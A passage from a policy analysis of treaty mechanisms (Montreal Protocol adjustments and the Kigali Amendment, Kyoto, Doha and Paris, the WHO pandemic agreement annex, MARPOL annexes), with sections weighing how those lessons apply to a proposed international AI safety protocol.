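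Suppose 150 developing countries and 48 industrialised ones vote. The proposal needs 132 votes in all, with at least 76 from developing countries and 25 from industrialised ones. Either group can therefore block a change if half of its voting members oppose it, but no single country can, however much of the chemical it makes. The large consumers conceded this rule in an amendment agreed in London in 1990. It replaced the original 1987 requirement that the two-thirds majority represent at least half of the parties' total consumption, which had given the United States and the European Community far more power.

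An adjustment binds all parties and normally takes effect six months after the UN Secretary-General, as the Protocol's depositary, notifies them. It needs no ratification, and no party can opt out by objecting. An outvoted government can only comply, break the Protocol or leave it. Leaving requires a year's notice and exposes the country to the trade limits described below.

In practice, the parties have adopted their adjustments by consensus. The voting rule probably helps them reach it, because a government that holds out alone knows that the others could outvote it.

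Governments could accept this power partly because its scope was narrow. Article 2(9) applies only to chemicals already on the lists, so in 1987 a vote could at most ban eight named substances. Before ratifying, a government could ask its own industry what such a ban would cost.

The parties soon used the procedure to phase out CFCs. In London in 1990, they replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000. In Copenhagen in 1992, they brought the deadline for industrialised countries forward to 1996. The Copenhagen change took effect in September 1993, ten months after the meeting.

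### Adding a chemical: the Kigali Amendment

To add a chemical to the lists, the parties must use article 2(10) rather than article 2(9). Article 2(10) requires them to follow the amendment procedure in the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, so each state has to ratify the addition before it is bound. The parties have treated every addition as an amendment that needs ratification, although article 2(10) also mentions a two-thirds vote, which might suggest that a vote is enough.

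The parties often adopt adjustments and amendments at the same meeting. In Copenhagen they moved the phase-out date for CFCs forward by adjustment and added HCFCs and methyl bromide by amendment. The earlier date applied to every party within ten months. Twelve years later, by Gehring's count, 24 parties had still not joined the amendment.

An adjustment that is "binding on all parties" binds only those that have already accepted control of the chemical in question. For example, a party that has never ratified the amendment adding methyl bromide has no limit on that chemical for a later adjustment to tighten.

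The largest addition so far is hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). Companies adopted these gases to replace CFCs and HCFCs because HFCs do not destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), HFC consumption was growing by 10–15% a year in 2016. After seven years of negotiation, the parties agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, on 15 October 2016 to add HFCs as Annex F.

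Extending an ozone treaty to HFCs, which do not deplete ozone, needed some legal justification. The secretariat points to the Vienna Convention's general duty to protect health and the environment, which extends to changes in the climate that affect the ozone layer. This vague wording from 1985 proved useful three decades later. In practice, the Protocol also suited HFCs better than the climate treaties, which control emissions, because it already limited production and consumption of similar chemicals in the same industries.

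Parties measure HFCs by their effect on the climate and must reduce them from a baseline, without ending their use completely:

| Parties | First limits | Final reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrialised countries | 2019 | 85% by 2036 |
| Most developing countries | 2024 | 80% by 2045 |
| A second group of developing countries, including India, Pakistan and several Gulf states | 2028 | 85% by 2047 |

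The Kigali Amendment needed only 20 ratifications to take effect and had them more than a year before its starting date, 1 January 2019. Wider acceptance took much longer. The official count was 155 parties in October 2023, 160 in November 2024 and 169 in November 2025. By 18 November 2026 it had reached 176 of the Protocol's 198 parties, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda: Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%* (2026). The 22 that had not ratified it included Algeria, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Libya.

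Counting parties exaggerates the gap in ratification, since those that had ratified by October 2026 were home to over 92% of the world's people. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. The delay is still long compared with the usual six months for an adjustment. But now that HFCs are on the list, the parties can also use adjustments to tighten the HFC limits for every party that has ratified.

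### Why states joined and stayed

A healthier ozone layer also benefits countries outside the Protocol, so a government could have stayed out, kept using cheap CFCs and perhaps attracted factories from countries with limits. The Protocol's drafters tried to make this unprofitable.

Article 4 required parties to stop importing the listed chemicals from non-parties within a year of the Protocol's entry into force, and later to stop exporting to them. The parties extended the import ban to products that contain CFCs or halons, and undertook to discourage exports of the technology for making these chemicals. A country that stayed out would lose more foreign suppliers and customers as other countries joined. The article is lenient toward a non-party that can show it meets the Protocol's limits, so it penalizes uncontrolled use of the chemicals more than refusal to join.

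The trade limits therefore meet Gehring's condition for drawing in reluctant states. From 2033, the Kigali Amendment will also ban trade in HFCs with states that have not accepted its limits. Until then, countries lose little by staying outside it.

Threats alone would probably not have persuaded poorer countries, which had done little to cause the damage. Article 5 gives developing countries extra time, initially ten years, if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person when they joined. The delay also let them wait while richer countries developed and paid for the first generation of replacements.

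Even so, China and India stayed out at first. They wanted help with the cost of converting their factories, and in 1990 the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, to which industrialised countries contribute. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund pays the additional costs of compliance, such as refitting a refrigerator factory to use a different gas. *Expanding the Watch*, from the UN's World Meteorological Organization, describes how an executive committee runs the fund and how UN agencies and the World Bank carry out most of the projects.

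Paying for compliance remains contentious. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, $360 million of it new and the rest left over from earlier years. The secretariat called this adequate, but the treaty's experts had estimated the need at between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda: Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test* (2026). The parties provided between 41% and 57% of that estimate. Either the estimate was too high or some countries will receive less help than they need to meet their HFC limits.

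The experts who made this estimate belong to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, one of three panels that advise the parties. The other two study the atmosphere and the effects of ozone loss on health and the environment. Article 6 requires an assessment at least every four years, and the parties must base adjustments on these assessments. The technology panel includes engineers from the affected industries, who know whether a replacement works and what it costs. Their knowledge helps governments answer companies that claim a phase-out is impossible, but their role also gives industry a voice in setting its own limits.

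### What the treaties have achieved

The Ozone Secretariat reports that parties have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. The atmosphere responds more slowly because many of these gases last for decades. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that their levels in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third since they peaked around 2000, relative to levels before the ozone hole.

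The UN's 2022 scientific assessment, the latest published in full, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies stayed in place. It also estimated that the Kigali Amendment would avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) from NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency.

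The size of the ozone hole in a single year can be a misleading sign of whether the ozone layer is recovering. The 2025 hole was small, but the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, reaching 10.5 million square miles on 18 September (ABC News, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026). NOAA (2026) attributes the greater ozone loss to weather and considers the long-term recovery still on track.

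The feedstock exemption is a more serious problem. The Protocol does not count chemicals used as feedstock towards production, so a country can comply fully and still emit them. The 99.5% figure presumably excludes them for the same reason. The parties had assumed that only 0.5% of feedstock would escape into the air and that factories would need less of it over time. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) find that emissions are well above what these assumptions implied. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports new research suggesting that feedstock emissions, together with space debris, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade.

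Scientists can detect such failures by measuring gases in the atmosphere, which they can do without anyone's permission. They have found more HFC-23, an especially potent greenhouse gas, than countries' reports explain, but detecting a discrepancy does not establish who is responsible. In November 2026 the parties responded by encouraging voluntary data sharing and asking for more analysis. They could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations or on measures to improve licensing and combat illegal trade.

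### Which of these conditions hold for AI

Production of the chemicals was concentrated in a small number of companies, based mostly in industrialised countries, but in 1987 many uses of CFCs had no commercial replacement. Companies invested heavily in finding replacements once they knew that limits were coming. The history therefore supports only part of the usual explanation for the Protocol's success, which is that a few companies made the chemicals, replacements were available and the science was clear.

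The science was also less settled than it now appears. British researchers published their discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in May 1985, two months after states had adopted the Vienna Convention. Governments adopted the Protocol, whose preamble refers to "precautionary measures", before scientists had firm proof that CFCs caused the hole. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) calls science one of the foundations of the Protocol's success. That seems fair, but science did more to tighten the limits than to secure the first ones.

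AI comes closest to meeting the first of the three conditions. Few companies can train the most powerful systems, because training requires huge numbers of advanced chips. The core group that Cass-Beggs and colleagues envisage would depend on the number of such companies staying small, and cheaper computing could increase it. Restricting a few producers also does less good after one of them has published a dangerous model, because people can go on copying it, whereas a factory can use a tonne of CFC-11 only once.

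Having few producers makes agreement easier only if their governments want it. In 1987 the main producers of ozone-depleting chemicals were in the United States, Western Europe and Japan, which were allies, and the United States was pressing for strict limits. The leading AI developers are in the United States and China, which are rivals, and President Trump opposes global rules.

The availability of replacements is the condition that AI most clearly fails to meet. A refrigerator that uses another gas instead of CFCs keeps food just as cold, and the companies that lost the CFC market could sell the new gas. A company barred from training a more capable AI system has no comparable product to sell, because customers and governments want the capability itself. Restrictions on AI would also have military and strategic drawbacks that restrictions on refrigerants never had.

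This could change if researchers learned to build equally capable systems that were reliably under control. These would then replace dangerous systems, much as in the slower of the two futures that Cass-Beggs and colleagues describe. The ozone case gives some reason to think a firm future limit can encourage companies to look for such replacements. But AI researchers do not have as clear a target as chemists did in 1987, when they had a good idea of what kind of molecule they needed.

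Governments can act before the science is complete, as they did in 1987, but they had an agreed way to measure the problem then. Ozone-depleting potentials let them add different chemicals together, and a ton of CFC-11 did the same damage wherever someone released it. The danger of an AI system depends on who uses it, what tools it has and how it behaves, and experts disagree widely about how likely the worst outcomes are. A vote can lower a limit quickly, but for AI the parties would first have to agree on what number represents the danger. Outsiders can also detect unreported emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals in the atmosphere, but they have no comparable way to detect a dangerous AI system that a government has not reported.

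The Protocol's trade limits look easier to copy than these background conditions, and the economic incentives that Villalobos and Maas propose for an AI treaty would work similarly. The ozone limits applied to goods that had to be shipped across borders. Advanced chips also have to be shipped, but a model can be downloaded, so a ban on trade with non-parties would be much easier to enforce for chips than for models. The main chip-producing countries would also need to join the treaty, since they have the chips to withhold from non-parties.

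## Climate and pandemic agreements: obligations left for later

The ozone parties had binding limits on chemicals less than four years after they adopted a general convention. Governments used the same method for climate change and took almost 13 years to get binding limits. In May 2025 the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a pandemic agreement but left its most disputed duties to an annex. They have not finished the annex, and no state can sign the agreement until they do.

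### A convention that lists countries

States adopted the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change in May 1992, and it entered into force in March 1994. Its aim is to keep greenhouse gases below a level that would dangerously disturb the climate. The ozone protocol's annexes mostly list chemicals, but the climate convention's two annexes list countries. They divide the parties into three groups:

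| Group | Members in 1992 | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Annex I | The OECD countries, plus Russia and other formerly communist states in Europe | Adopt policies to limit emissions, with the aim of returning to 1990 levels by 2000 |
| Annex II | Only the OECD countries in Annex I | The Annex I duties, and also helping developing countries with their costs |
| Neither annex | Developing countries | General duties, such as counting their emissions and having a national programme |

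The emissions aim was so loosely worded that few governments treated it as a firm limit. The division into groups lasted much longer. The parties can amend the lists, but only if the country concerned agrees. Turkey persuaded the others to remove it from Annex II in 2001, and Malta and Cyprus later joined Annex I at their own request. Mexico and South Korea joined the OECD in the 1990s but stayed out of both annexes. China became the largest emitter of carbon dioxide in about 2006 but still counted as a developing country, with no limit on its emissions.

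The parties also never agreed on a general voting rule for their conference. They therefore adopt protocols and nearly all other decisions by consensus.

### The Kyoto Protocol: a target for each country

In 1995 the first conference of the parties concluded that the 1992 aim was inadequate. It opened negotiations on binding limits for the Annex I countries and ruled out any new duties for the rest. These negotiations produced the Kyoto Protocol in December 1997.

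The Protocol has two annexes of its own. Annex A lists the gases it covers, and Annex B gives each industrialised country a target, as a percentage of its emissions in a base year, usually 1990. The targets covered the five years from 2008 to 2012, and together they were meant to reduce these countries' emissions by at least 5%. A country's total allowance for the period was:

**Allowance = 5 × target × base-year emissions**

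Suppose Ardia emitted 200 million tonnes in 1990 and had a target of 92% of that amount. It could emit 5 × 0.92 × 200 = 920 million tonnes over the five years. It could exceed the average of 184 million tonnes in a cold year if it emitted correspondingly less in another. If it expected to emit 950 million tonnes in all, it could buy an allowance of 30 million tonnes from a country with some to spare.

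Unlike the ozone parties, the Kyoto parties cannot tighten these targets by vote. Under article 21, they may adopt a change to Annex B only with the written consent of the country concerned, and the change then needs ratification. They can change technical annexes more easily, by tacit acceptance, which binds every country that does not object within six months. Kyoto's drafters thus put the most important numbers in an annex but made that annex harder to change than the main text.

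### How the entry condition created vetoes

According to the booklet *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*, the Protocol could enter into force only after at least 55 parties to the convention had ratified it. These parties had to include industrialised countries that together had produced at least 55% of all industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

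The emissions condition had a sensible purpose. Without it, 55 small countries could have started the Protocol while most large emitters stayed outside, and the few industrialised countries among them would have carried the costs alone. But it also gave bargaining power to the countries with the largest shares:

| | Target, as % of base-year emissions | Share of industrialised countries' 1990 CO₂ |
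|---|---|---|
| United States | 93 | 36.1% |
| European Union (15 members) | 92 | 24.2% |
| Russia | 100 | 17.4% |
| Japan | 94 | 8.5% |
| Canada | 94 | 3.3% |
| Australia | 108 | 2.1% |

No single country could block the Protocol at first. If the United States refused, the others still had 63.9%, but this was only 8.9 percentage points above the threshold, so Russia could then block it alone.

In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that limited American emissions without also limiting those of developing countries. President Clinton's government signed the Protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in March 2001. Australia then refused too, which reduced the available share of emissions to 61.8%. Japan, with 8.5%, could now also block the Protocol.

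Both countries used their position in the 2001 talks on the detailed rules to obtain generous credit for carbon absorbed by their forests, and Russia's allowance nearly doubled. Japan ratified in 2002. The Protocol had the required 55 countries by May of that year, but it still needed Russia, which ratified in November 2004. By then the European Union had also agreed to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. Russia's target cost it almost nothing, because its emissions had fallen far below the 1990 level when the Soviet economy collapsed.

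The Protocol entered into force in February 2005. If an AI protocol had a similar condition based on shares of the world's computing power, the states that host most of that power would have the same bargaining power.

### The Doha Amendment

Kyoto's first target period ended in 2012, and the parties needed an amendment to set targets for later years. They adopted one in Doha on 8 December 2012, three weeks before the period ended, with targets for 2013 to 2020. According to IISD, a research institute that follows environmental negotiations, participating countries were to cut emissions by 18% from 1990 levels, compared with an average of 5% in the first period.

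Several large emitters refused to take part. The United States had never joined Kyoto, and Canada left it that same month. Japan, Russia and New Zealand remained parties but would not accept new targets.

The amendment had no emissions condition, so the large emitters had no veto. It needed acceptance by three-quarters of Kyoto's parties, which UNFCCC, the climate convention's secretariat, calculates as 144 countries. Only 37 countries had targets in the amendment, so at least 107 acceptances had to come from countries whose emissions it did not limit. Those governments had no strong reason to oppose it or to put it through their cabinets and parliaments.

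The acceptance dates in the United Nations' *Doha Amendment to the Kyoto Protocol* (2012) show how slowly countries accepted the amendment. Five did so in 2013: the United Arab Emirates, Barbados, Mauritius, Bangladesh and Monaco. The European Union, which had the largest commitment, did not accept it until 21 December 2017. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had targets but had not accepted the amendment when it took effect.

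The amendment would enter into force 90 days after enough countries had accepted it, so the final acceptance had to come by 2 October 2020 for it to take effect that year. Bolivia, Angola, Ghana and Jamaica accepted in the two weeks before that date. Climate Home News' *Nigeria, Jamaica bring closure to the Kyoto Protocol era, in last-minute dash* (2020) reports that Nigeria became the 144th country to accept, hours before the deadline. The amendment took effect on 31 December 2020, the last day of the eight years it governed.

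According to UNFCCC, the convention's executive secretary, Patricia Espinosa, called this "a strong signal of a unified, multilateral commitment". That is hard to accept, because the commitment was legally binding for only one day of the period in which countries could still have changed their emissions. But the delay probably did less damage than one might expect from the dates. When the European Union accepted the amendment, it declared that its own laws to meet the target were already in force. Its member states wanted to cut emissions and did so without waiting for the treaty, and the amendment put no pressure on states that did not want to.

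### Why the Paris Agreement was fast

The Paris Agreement was adopted on 12 December 2015 and entered into force less than 11 months later, on 4 November 2016. Like the Kyoto Protocol, it required 55 parties and 55% of emissions, but the percentage was of the whole world's emissions. China had about 20% and the United States about 18%, so even together they could not have blocked it. Under Kyoto, Russia had been able to block entry into force with 17.4% of a smaller total.

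The United States and China joined the Paris Agreement together in September 2016. Governments were also in a hurry because Donald Trump, who had promised to leave the agreement, might win the American presidential election on 8 November.

The more important reason for the speed is that the agreement required much less of its parties. It has no equivalent of Annex B. Each party decides its own target, called a nationally determined contribution, and enters it in a public register. Parties must submit a new contribution every five years, which is supposed to go further than the last, and they must report on their progress. They have no legal obligation to achieve the target, and the committee that oversees compliance is not allowed to punish them.

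This let the American president accept the agreement without the Senate's approval. On the last day in Paris, American lawyers noticed that the text said developed countries "shall" have economy-wide targets for cutting emissions. The word would have created a binding duty, which might have required that approval, so the conference changed it to "should" before adopting the text.

The agreement also replaced the old division of countries with duties that mostly apply to all, so China and India now submit targets too. A target can change without an amendment or ratification, which avoids the ratification problem that ruined the Doha Amendment. But governments can choose weak targets, and their combined pledges still fall well short of the agreement's goal of keeping warming well below 2°C. Countries can also leave easily. The United States left in 2020, returned in 2021 and left again in January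 2026.

The Paris Agreement gained nearly universal membership by letting each country decide how much to cut its emissions, the question Kyoto's negotiators had fought over. A strict treaty that included all large emitters would be an unfair comparison, since they had already refused one. Even weak pledges help somewhat against climate change, because the danger grows with total emissions. They help less where one country's failure to restrain itself can cause the whole harm, which is the situation the proposed AI safety protocol is meant to prevent.

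### The WHO Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

WHO's members began negotiating a pandemic agreement after COVID-19 and adopted it on 20 May 2025. No state voted against it in committee the day before. Third World Network (2025), an advocacy group that supports developing countries' positions, lists 11 states that abstained, including Italy, Poland, Russia and Iran. Some of them abstained because the agreement's annex did not yet exist.

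Most of the agreement's duties are general. Parties must strengthen their disease surveillance, health systems and regulators, but usually only as far as national law and available resources allow. The text also denies WHO any authority to order vaccinations or lockdowns ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025).

The exception is Article 12, which creates the Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) system for sharing dangerous pathogens and the products that companies develop from them. In a pandemic, each participating manufacturer is to give WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of the vaccines, treatments and tests it makes against the disease. The manufacturer must donate at least 10% of its production, and WHO can buy the rest of the 20% at affordable prices. WHO would distribute these products according to risk and need.

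The agreement gives these percentages, but article 12 leaves the definition of "participating manufacturer" to the annex. So a government reading the agreement today cannot tell which companies would have to contribute, what they would receive in return, or which pathogens the system would cover.

Negotiators put all this in an annex rather than an optional protocol, so a state that joins the agreement must also accept the annex. The agreement does allow reservations that are compatible with its purpose, and some states may try to use them. Under Article 31, the agreement opens for signature only after WHO's governing assembly has adopted the annex. It then needs 60 ratifications to take effect. Article 12 requires all parts of the PABS system to start at the same time, so that countries do not have to hand over samples before the rules on vaccines are in effect.

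Later changes to the annex could be slow. Under the text in "The World and Japan" Database, the parties can adopt an amendment by a three-quarters vote if consensus fails, but it takes effect only after two-thirds of them accept it, and only for those that do. For annexes that deal only with procedure, administration, or scientific and technical matters, the conference may choose instead to treat a party as having accepted a change unless it objects within six months. The parties could therefore disagree about whether a change to the list of pathogens, for example, is technical.

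### Samples, sequences and vaccines

The dispute is older than COVID-19. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending WHO samples of a dangerous bird flu virus, because foreign companies were using such samples to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. WHO's members agreed on a sharing arrangement for pandemic influenza in 2011, but it does not cover other diseases. In 2021 rich countries bought most of the early COVID-19 vaccines.

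Countries that expect to supply samples therefore want a guaranteed return. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* that Algeria, speaking for the African countries at the November 2026 talks, called access and benefit sharing "two inseparable pillars" and rejected a system of "access by design and benefit by convenience". Indonesia said that no country wants to depend on charity in the next pandemic.

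Countries with large drug industries accept that benefits should be shared, but they generally want scientists and companies to get samples and data quickly, with few conditions. The European Union's *Sixth meeting of the open-ended Intergovernmental Working Group* (2026) describes the annex as a way to share pathogens rapidly while "significantly improving equitable access" to products. Both sides could accept that description, but they disagree about what a company must sign and when.

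Suppose a new virus appears in Bersk, and a company in Corvia wants to make a vaccine. The company can often design one from the virus's genetic sequence, which is a computer file, so it may not need a sample. If Bersk's scientists put the sequence in an open database, the company can download it without promising anything.

*WHA79* (Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that many developing countries want the company to sign a binding contract when it gets access. The South Centre (2026), an organisation of developing countries, wants standard contracts to be the system's main legal basis. The African countries' "federated model" would give Bersk still more control. The samples and data would stay with Bersk or its region, and the company would need an agreement with Bersk or the region as well as a benefit-sharing contract with WHO.

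James Love of Knowledge Ecology International, which campaigns for access to medicines, thinks this gives suppliers much less leverage than they hope, because many people will hold the same material and companies can find pathogens elsewhere (Love, 2026, *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*). If a traveller from Bersk fell ill in Corvia, the company could take a sample in a local hospital and owe Bersk nothing. Love also argues that contracts would slow scientific cooperation, and that tracking who used which sequence may be technically impractical.

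Pakistan answered part of this at the November meeting, saying that finding a sequence somewhere is different from having timely, lawful and traceable access to it. A company may well prefer a dependable supply of data on new variants to whatever it can get from one sick traveller. But it would probably not give up a tenth of its production in the middle of a pandemic to have that supply.

Love proposes that governments impose the duty when they authorise or buy a vaccine, since a company cannot avoid that step. This would be easier to enforce. However, the governments with the most influence over companies at that point are those of the largest markets, and many of them resist strict duties. Bersk could threaten to refuse approval, but it needs the vaccine. The proposed AI protocols on access and benefit sharing face a similar difficulty, because a model, like a sequence, is a file that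 people can copy.

### What has happened since adoption

Under the resolution that adopted the agreement, a working group was to finish the annex for the assembly of May 2026 (WHO, 2025). The group started work in July 2025 but missed the deadline. On 1 May 2026, at the end of an extra session, its members agreed that they needed more time (WHO, 2026).

At the assembly later that month, all member states supported an extension, as Health Policy Watch's *Member States Support Extending Talks on Pandemic Agreement Annex, Propose New ‘Method’* reports. According to WHO's *Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly* (2026), the new deadline is the May 2027 assembly, with the option of a special session in 2026 if the group finishes early. The decision, which Third World Network reproduces, also directs the group to develop the legally binding contracts. Developing countries had asked for this, but the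 decision does not settle whether companies would have to sign the contracts before they get access.

The group was still discussing basic terms in September. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO*, describes a calm meeting that reached no consensus on the definition of a "pathogen with pandemic potential", on the role of laboratories and databases, or on an advisory body. A note in the draft left open whether to exclude influenza viruses. Some delegations saw no reason to rush with so much at stake. That same month, one of the agreement's original negotiators warned against losing momentum (*Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, Health Policy Watch, 2026).

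The ninth round ended on 13 November 2026, again without an agreement. The Brazilian co-chair, Tovar da Silva Nunes, reported considerable progress on access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Further rounds will follow in January, February and March, so a special session in 2026 is no longer realistic. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) restates the target of May 2027. WHO will also elect a new leader that month, and Patnaik expects the campaign to affect the talks (*Global Health Negotiations Proceed in the Backdrop of Elections at the WHO*, 2026).

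Even if the assembly adopts the annex in May 2027, the agreement will not bind anyone for some time. WHO's earlier convention on tobacco took 21 months from adoption to entry into force, and it needed only 40 ratifications. At the same pace, the pandemic agreement would enter into force in early 2029, almost four years after its adoption.

The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, may stay out of the agreement. It took no part in the final negotiations, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*, and it left WHO in January 2026. American companies could still sign contracts with WHO, because article 12 places the duty to supply vaccines in those contracts. But their government would not be obliged to make them sign or to let the vaccines leave the country.

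### Whether postponement helps

Negotiators deliberately postponed the annex. Health Policy Watch's *The pandemic agreement is adopted* explains that they designed the agreement to leave room for further talks, and that article 12 contains only the principles of the PABS system. Without the postponement, there would probably have been no agreement in May 2025. By adopting the text, states secured what they had already settled, including a fixed share of production, which *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025) describes as one of the developing countries' key requests. Later talks could then start from the 20% and 10% figures instead of renegotiating them.

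Delay can also give negotiators better information. In 1995 the UN's climate scientists concluded that humans were having a discernible influence on the climate, which strengthened the case for the binding targets adopted two years later. The parties to the ozone treaty gained even more from waiting, because companies developed replacements for ozone-depleting chemicals in the meantime.

More information helps less when the disagreement is about who should pay. Governments knew more about the climate in 1997 than in 1992, but the US Senate objected that developing countries had no emission limits, and the 1992 annexes had made the division between developed and developing countries hard to change. On pandemics, some of the open questions are technical, such as how a network of laboratories should work. But the African countries and the vaccine producers already understand each other's positions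 on contracts, and another year of evidence is unlikely to change them. Memories of COVID-19 are also fading, which makes it harder for governments to justify concessions at home. On these points, the charge that postponement only moves the deadlock to later talks seems right.

The rule against early signature was supposed to keep the contested annex from being forgotten. Without the rule, vaccine-producing countries could have joined the general agreement, obtained its surveillance provisions, and lost interest in the annex. This danger is real, since the United States ratified the climate convention in 1992 and then rejected the Kyoto Protocol.

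But Think Global Health's *World Health Assembly why multilateralism needs more solidarity* questions whether any country gains leverage from the rule. The delay caused by the rule seems to hurt supplier countries more than vaccine-producing ones, because producing countries can usually obtain sequences anyway and will be first in line for their own companies' vaccines. Meanwhile, even the undisputed parts of the agreement aren't binding. If a pandemic began tomorrow, the International Health Regulations, WHO's existing binding rules on detecting and reporting outbreaks, would still apply. But the agreement's new duties, such as sharing vaccines, would rest only on the 2025 resolution, which urges states to act voluntarily.

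## The ship pollution convention: one annex for each hazard

The *International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships* (1973), known as MARPOL, has six annexes in force, which contain nearly all of its practical duties. Its 20 articles mostly cover certificates, inspections and the procedure for changing the rules. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, administers the convention.

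Each annex deals with one kind of pollution and has its own equipment, limits and paperwork:

| Annex | Hazard | In effect since | Example of a duty | Main document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Oil | 1983 | Filter engine-room water to 15 parts of oil per million before discharge | Oil pollution certificate |
| II | Noxious liquids in bulk | 1987 | Wash tanks in port after the most harmful cargoes | Certificate for carrying these liquids |
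| III | Harmful goods in packages | 1992 | Label and stow packages safely | Cargo list or stowage plan |
| IV | Sewage | 2003 | Keep untreated sewage on board within 12 nautical miles of land | Sewage certificate |
| V | Garbage | 1988 | Throw no plastic overboard | Garbage record book |
| VI | Air emissions | 2005 | Burn low-sulphur fuel | Air pollution certificate |

A ship's flag state, the country where it is registered, issues the certificates or authorises a private firm to do so. Other parties must treat these certificates as equal to their own.

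### Oil and air compared

Washing out a tanker's cargo tanks produces large amounts of oily water. Annex I lets the crew pump it into the sea only while the ship is moving, more than 50 nautical miles from land and outside specially protected waters such as the Mediterranean. They may release at most 30 litres of oil per nautical mile, and for most tankers the total may not exceed one part in 30,000 of the cargo. After carrying 90,000 tonnes of oil, a tanker could therefore release up to three tonnes. The rest has to stay on board until a port can take it. A monitor measures the oil in the discharge, and the crew must log each operation. Annex I also requires large tankers ordered since July 1993 to have a double hull or an equivalent design.

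Annex VI limits air pollution from ships, mostly by regulating their fuel. Since 2020 the fuel may contain at most 0.5% sulphur, down from 3.5%, and in some coastal areas the limit is 0.1%. Ships may burn fuel with more sulphur if they have equipment that cleans the exhaust to the same standard. New engines must meet separate limits on nitrogen oxides. The annex also requires fuel suppliers to give each ship a note of the fuel's sulphur content and a sealed sample.

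Inspectors can test fuel in port, but they can rarely watch a crew pump out oil at sea. Annex I therefore depends heavily on monitors, log books and the design of the ship, which inspectors can check afterwards.

### Which annexes a state must accept

Every state that joins MARPOL must accept Annexes I and II. Under article 14, it may decline any of Annexes III, IV and V when it joins, and accept them later. Annex VI belongs to a separate protocol from 1997, which each state has to ratify.

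States that joined the treaty had to accept its annexes on both oil and chemicals, and this almost kept it from taking effect. It could enter into force only after 15 states with half the world's merchant tonnage had joined, and by 1976 it had three, with less than 1% of the tonnage. Governments were willing to control oil but did not yet know how ships and ports could meet the rules on chemicals. In 1978 they adopted a protocol that absorbed the convention and postponed Annex II, which contained the chemical rules, until at least three years after the protocol entered into force. The oil rules took effect in October 1983.

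About 160 states now accept Annexes I and II, and around 150 accept each of the optional ones, though the United States has never accepted the sewage annex. Annex VI has fewer parties. The IMO counts 108, and Global Maritime Forum's *A guide to the IMO’s Net-Zero Framework* more recently counts 111. But these states register about 97% of the world's fleet by tonnage, so the absence of other states matters less than their number suggests.

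The 1997 protocol took almost eight years to enter into force, but adding a new annex under Article 16 might have taken longer. Article 16 requires express acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, which together must have half the world's shipping tonnage. The protocol needed the same share of tonnage but only 15 states.

### Tacit acceptance, step by step

Once an annex is in force, the parties can change it much faster by tacit acceptance. InforMEA, the UN's portal for environmental treaties, reproduces the procedure in article 16:

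| Step | What happens | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|
| Circulation | The IMO sends the proposal to all its members and all parties | 6 months |
| Adoption | Two-thirds of the parties present and voting in the IMO's environment committee approve it | One meeting |
| Objection | The amendment fails if one-third of the parties object, or parties with half the world's tonnage | 10 months |
| Entry into force | The amendment binds every party that has not declined it | 6 months |

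An amendment takes at least 22 months from first circulation to take effect, or 16 months from adoption. If the committee adopted one on 1 January 2027, governments could object until 1 November 2027, and the amendment could take effect as early as 1 May 2028. Only parties to the annex in question count, and abstentions do not count as votes.

Under the 1954 oil convention, which MARPOL replaced, two-thirds of the parties had to expressly accept an amendment before it took effect. Amendments adopted in 1969 took effect in 1978, and those adopted in 1971 never did. The number of acceptances required also rose as more states joined. Lloyd's List's *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules* cites the IMO's own acknowledgment that most amendments adopted under this method never entered into force.

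When the committee adopts a change to a MARPOL annex, it can still require express acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, together holding at least half the world's tonnage. If an annex has 108 parties, 36 must object to stop a change under the tacit procedure, while 72 must accept it under the express one. Inaction by 37 governments would therefore block a change only under the express procedure.

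A single party can also decline an amendment for itself, or declare that the amendment will bind it only after it gives express approval. Costa Rica went further when it joined in November 2025 by making a reservation to article 16, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships*. Amendments will take effect for Costa Rica under the article 16 procedure only if they count as "lower-ranking protocols" derived from the convention. The purpose is presumably to let technical changes through while leaving important ones to the legislature.

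### Inspecting ships from states that have not joined

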